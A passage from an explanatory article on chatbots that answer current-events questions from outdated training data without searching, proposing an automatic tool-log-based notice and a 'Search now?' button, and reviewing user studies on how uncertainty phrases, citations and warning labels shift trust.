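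The Tow Center's word "defect" shouldn't be read in the sense of product liability law either. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it provides compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data, which don't include being misinformed about Venezuela.

AI companies' own rules address the problem more directly, but nobody can enforce them. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" and "Use the right tool for the job" among the default behaviours in the first version. Flatly denying a real event without searching would go against both. However, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as partly a target, not a claim that the models already behave this way perfectly. Anthropic gives Opus 5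 a more specific instruction, to warn that its information on officeholders may be outdated, but the published prompt covers only chats with search off.

News organisations have focused on getting credit for their work. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, called on AI companies to make the original news source behind AI-generated material visible and accessible. An answer drawn from training data has no identifiable source to show, so a company could meet this demand for every answer that used search and still not tell users when no search ran.

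### A notice for answers from memory

For the question about company X, a suitable notice might read:

> No web search ran for this answer. The model's training data ends in June 2026, and today is 5 December 2026. Search now?

The software can fill in every part of this notice from the tool log, the model's documentation and the clock. The model shouldn't write the notice, since it could get these details wrong. The last two words should be a button that repeats the question with search on, like the option ChatGPT already has. For some subjects, the official cutoff will still overstate how recent the model's knowledge is.

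Other entries in the log need different wording:

| Tool log | Notice |
|---|---|
| Search call rejected or failed | "The chatbot tried to search, but the search failed. This answer may be out of date." |
| Search returned an empty list | "A web search at 14:05 returned no results. This answer may be out of date." |
| Search returned pages | "Searched at 14:05 for 'company X CEO 2026'", with links |

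The last notice would also appear if the model found the news about Ms Lund and ignored it. But the user would see the query and the links, and could find the mistake with one click.

Deciding when to show the notice is harder. Some responses, such as a birthday poem, don't need one, and people soon stop reading a warning they see all day. But if the notice appears only for questions about the present, a model that fails to recognise such a question will probably omit the notice as well as skip the search.

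Two changes would make this less likely. The software could automatically put a small, neutral label such as "No web search" on every answer from memory, and a separate program could decide when to show the full notice. If the model and the second program each missed 10% of the questions that needed a search, independently of each other, only 1% of them would get neither a search nor a full notice. In practice both would tend to miss the same difficult cases, such as a mayor mentioned in passing in an essay, so the real figure would be higher.

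### Do notices change what people believe?

Experiments suggest that people respond to related kinds of notices. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often, and answered more questions correctly. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The wording of a notice about search may therefore matter as much as whether the notice appears at all.

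Lowering users' trust does not always help them. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral tested highlighting that showed how confident an AI search engine was in its statements. The highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the results, even when the stated confidence was high. A notice about search could do similar harm, because many answers from memory are correct. If a chatbot names chief executives correctly from memory nine times out of ten, a notice that led people to reject all of those answers would do more harm than good. The button is important because it gives doubtful users something better to do than disbelieve the answer.

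Li and Aral found that links, by contrast, raised trust even when they were wrong or invented. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that randomly chosen citations also raised trust, but that trust was lower among people who had checked them. People therefore treat links as a sign of reliability, so it is risky for a product to use them as its only sign that a search ran.

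A notice on some answers can also affect how people judge the others. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people considered the false headlines without warnings more accurate. By analogy, users accustomed to seeing "No web search ran" might put too much trust in any answer without it, including one based on an old price list. This is a good reason to display the query and time on searched answers as well.

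These experiments tested doubt, links and fact-checking labels, and a notice about search might work differently. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing people right and wrong answers a model gave from memory, with and without the notice, and recording how often they accept each answer and how often they press the button. A good notice would make people accept far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. It would also lead most people to press the button when the question is about that morning's news.
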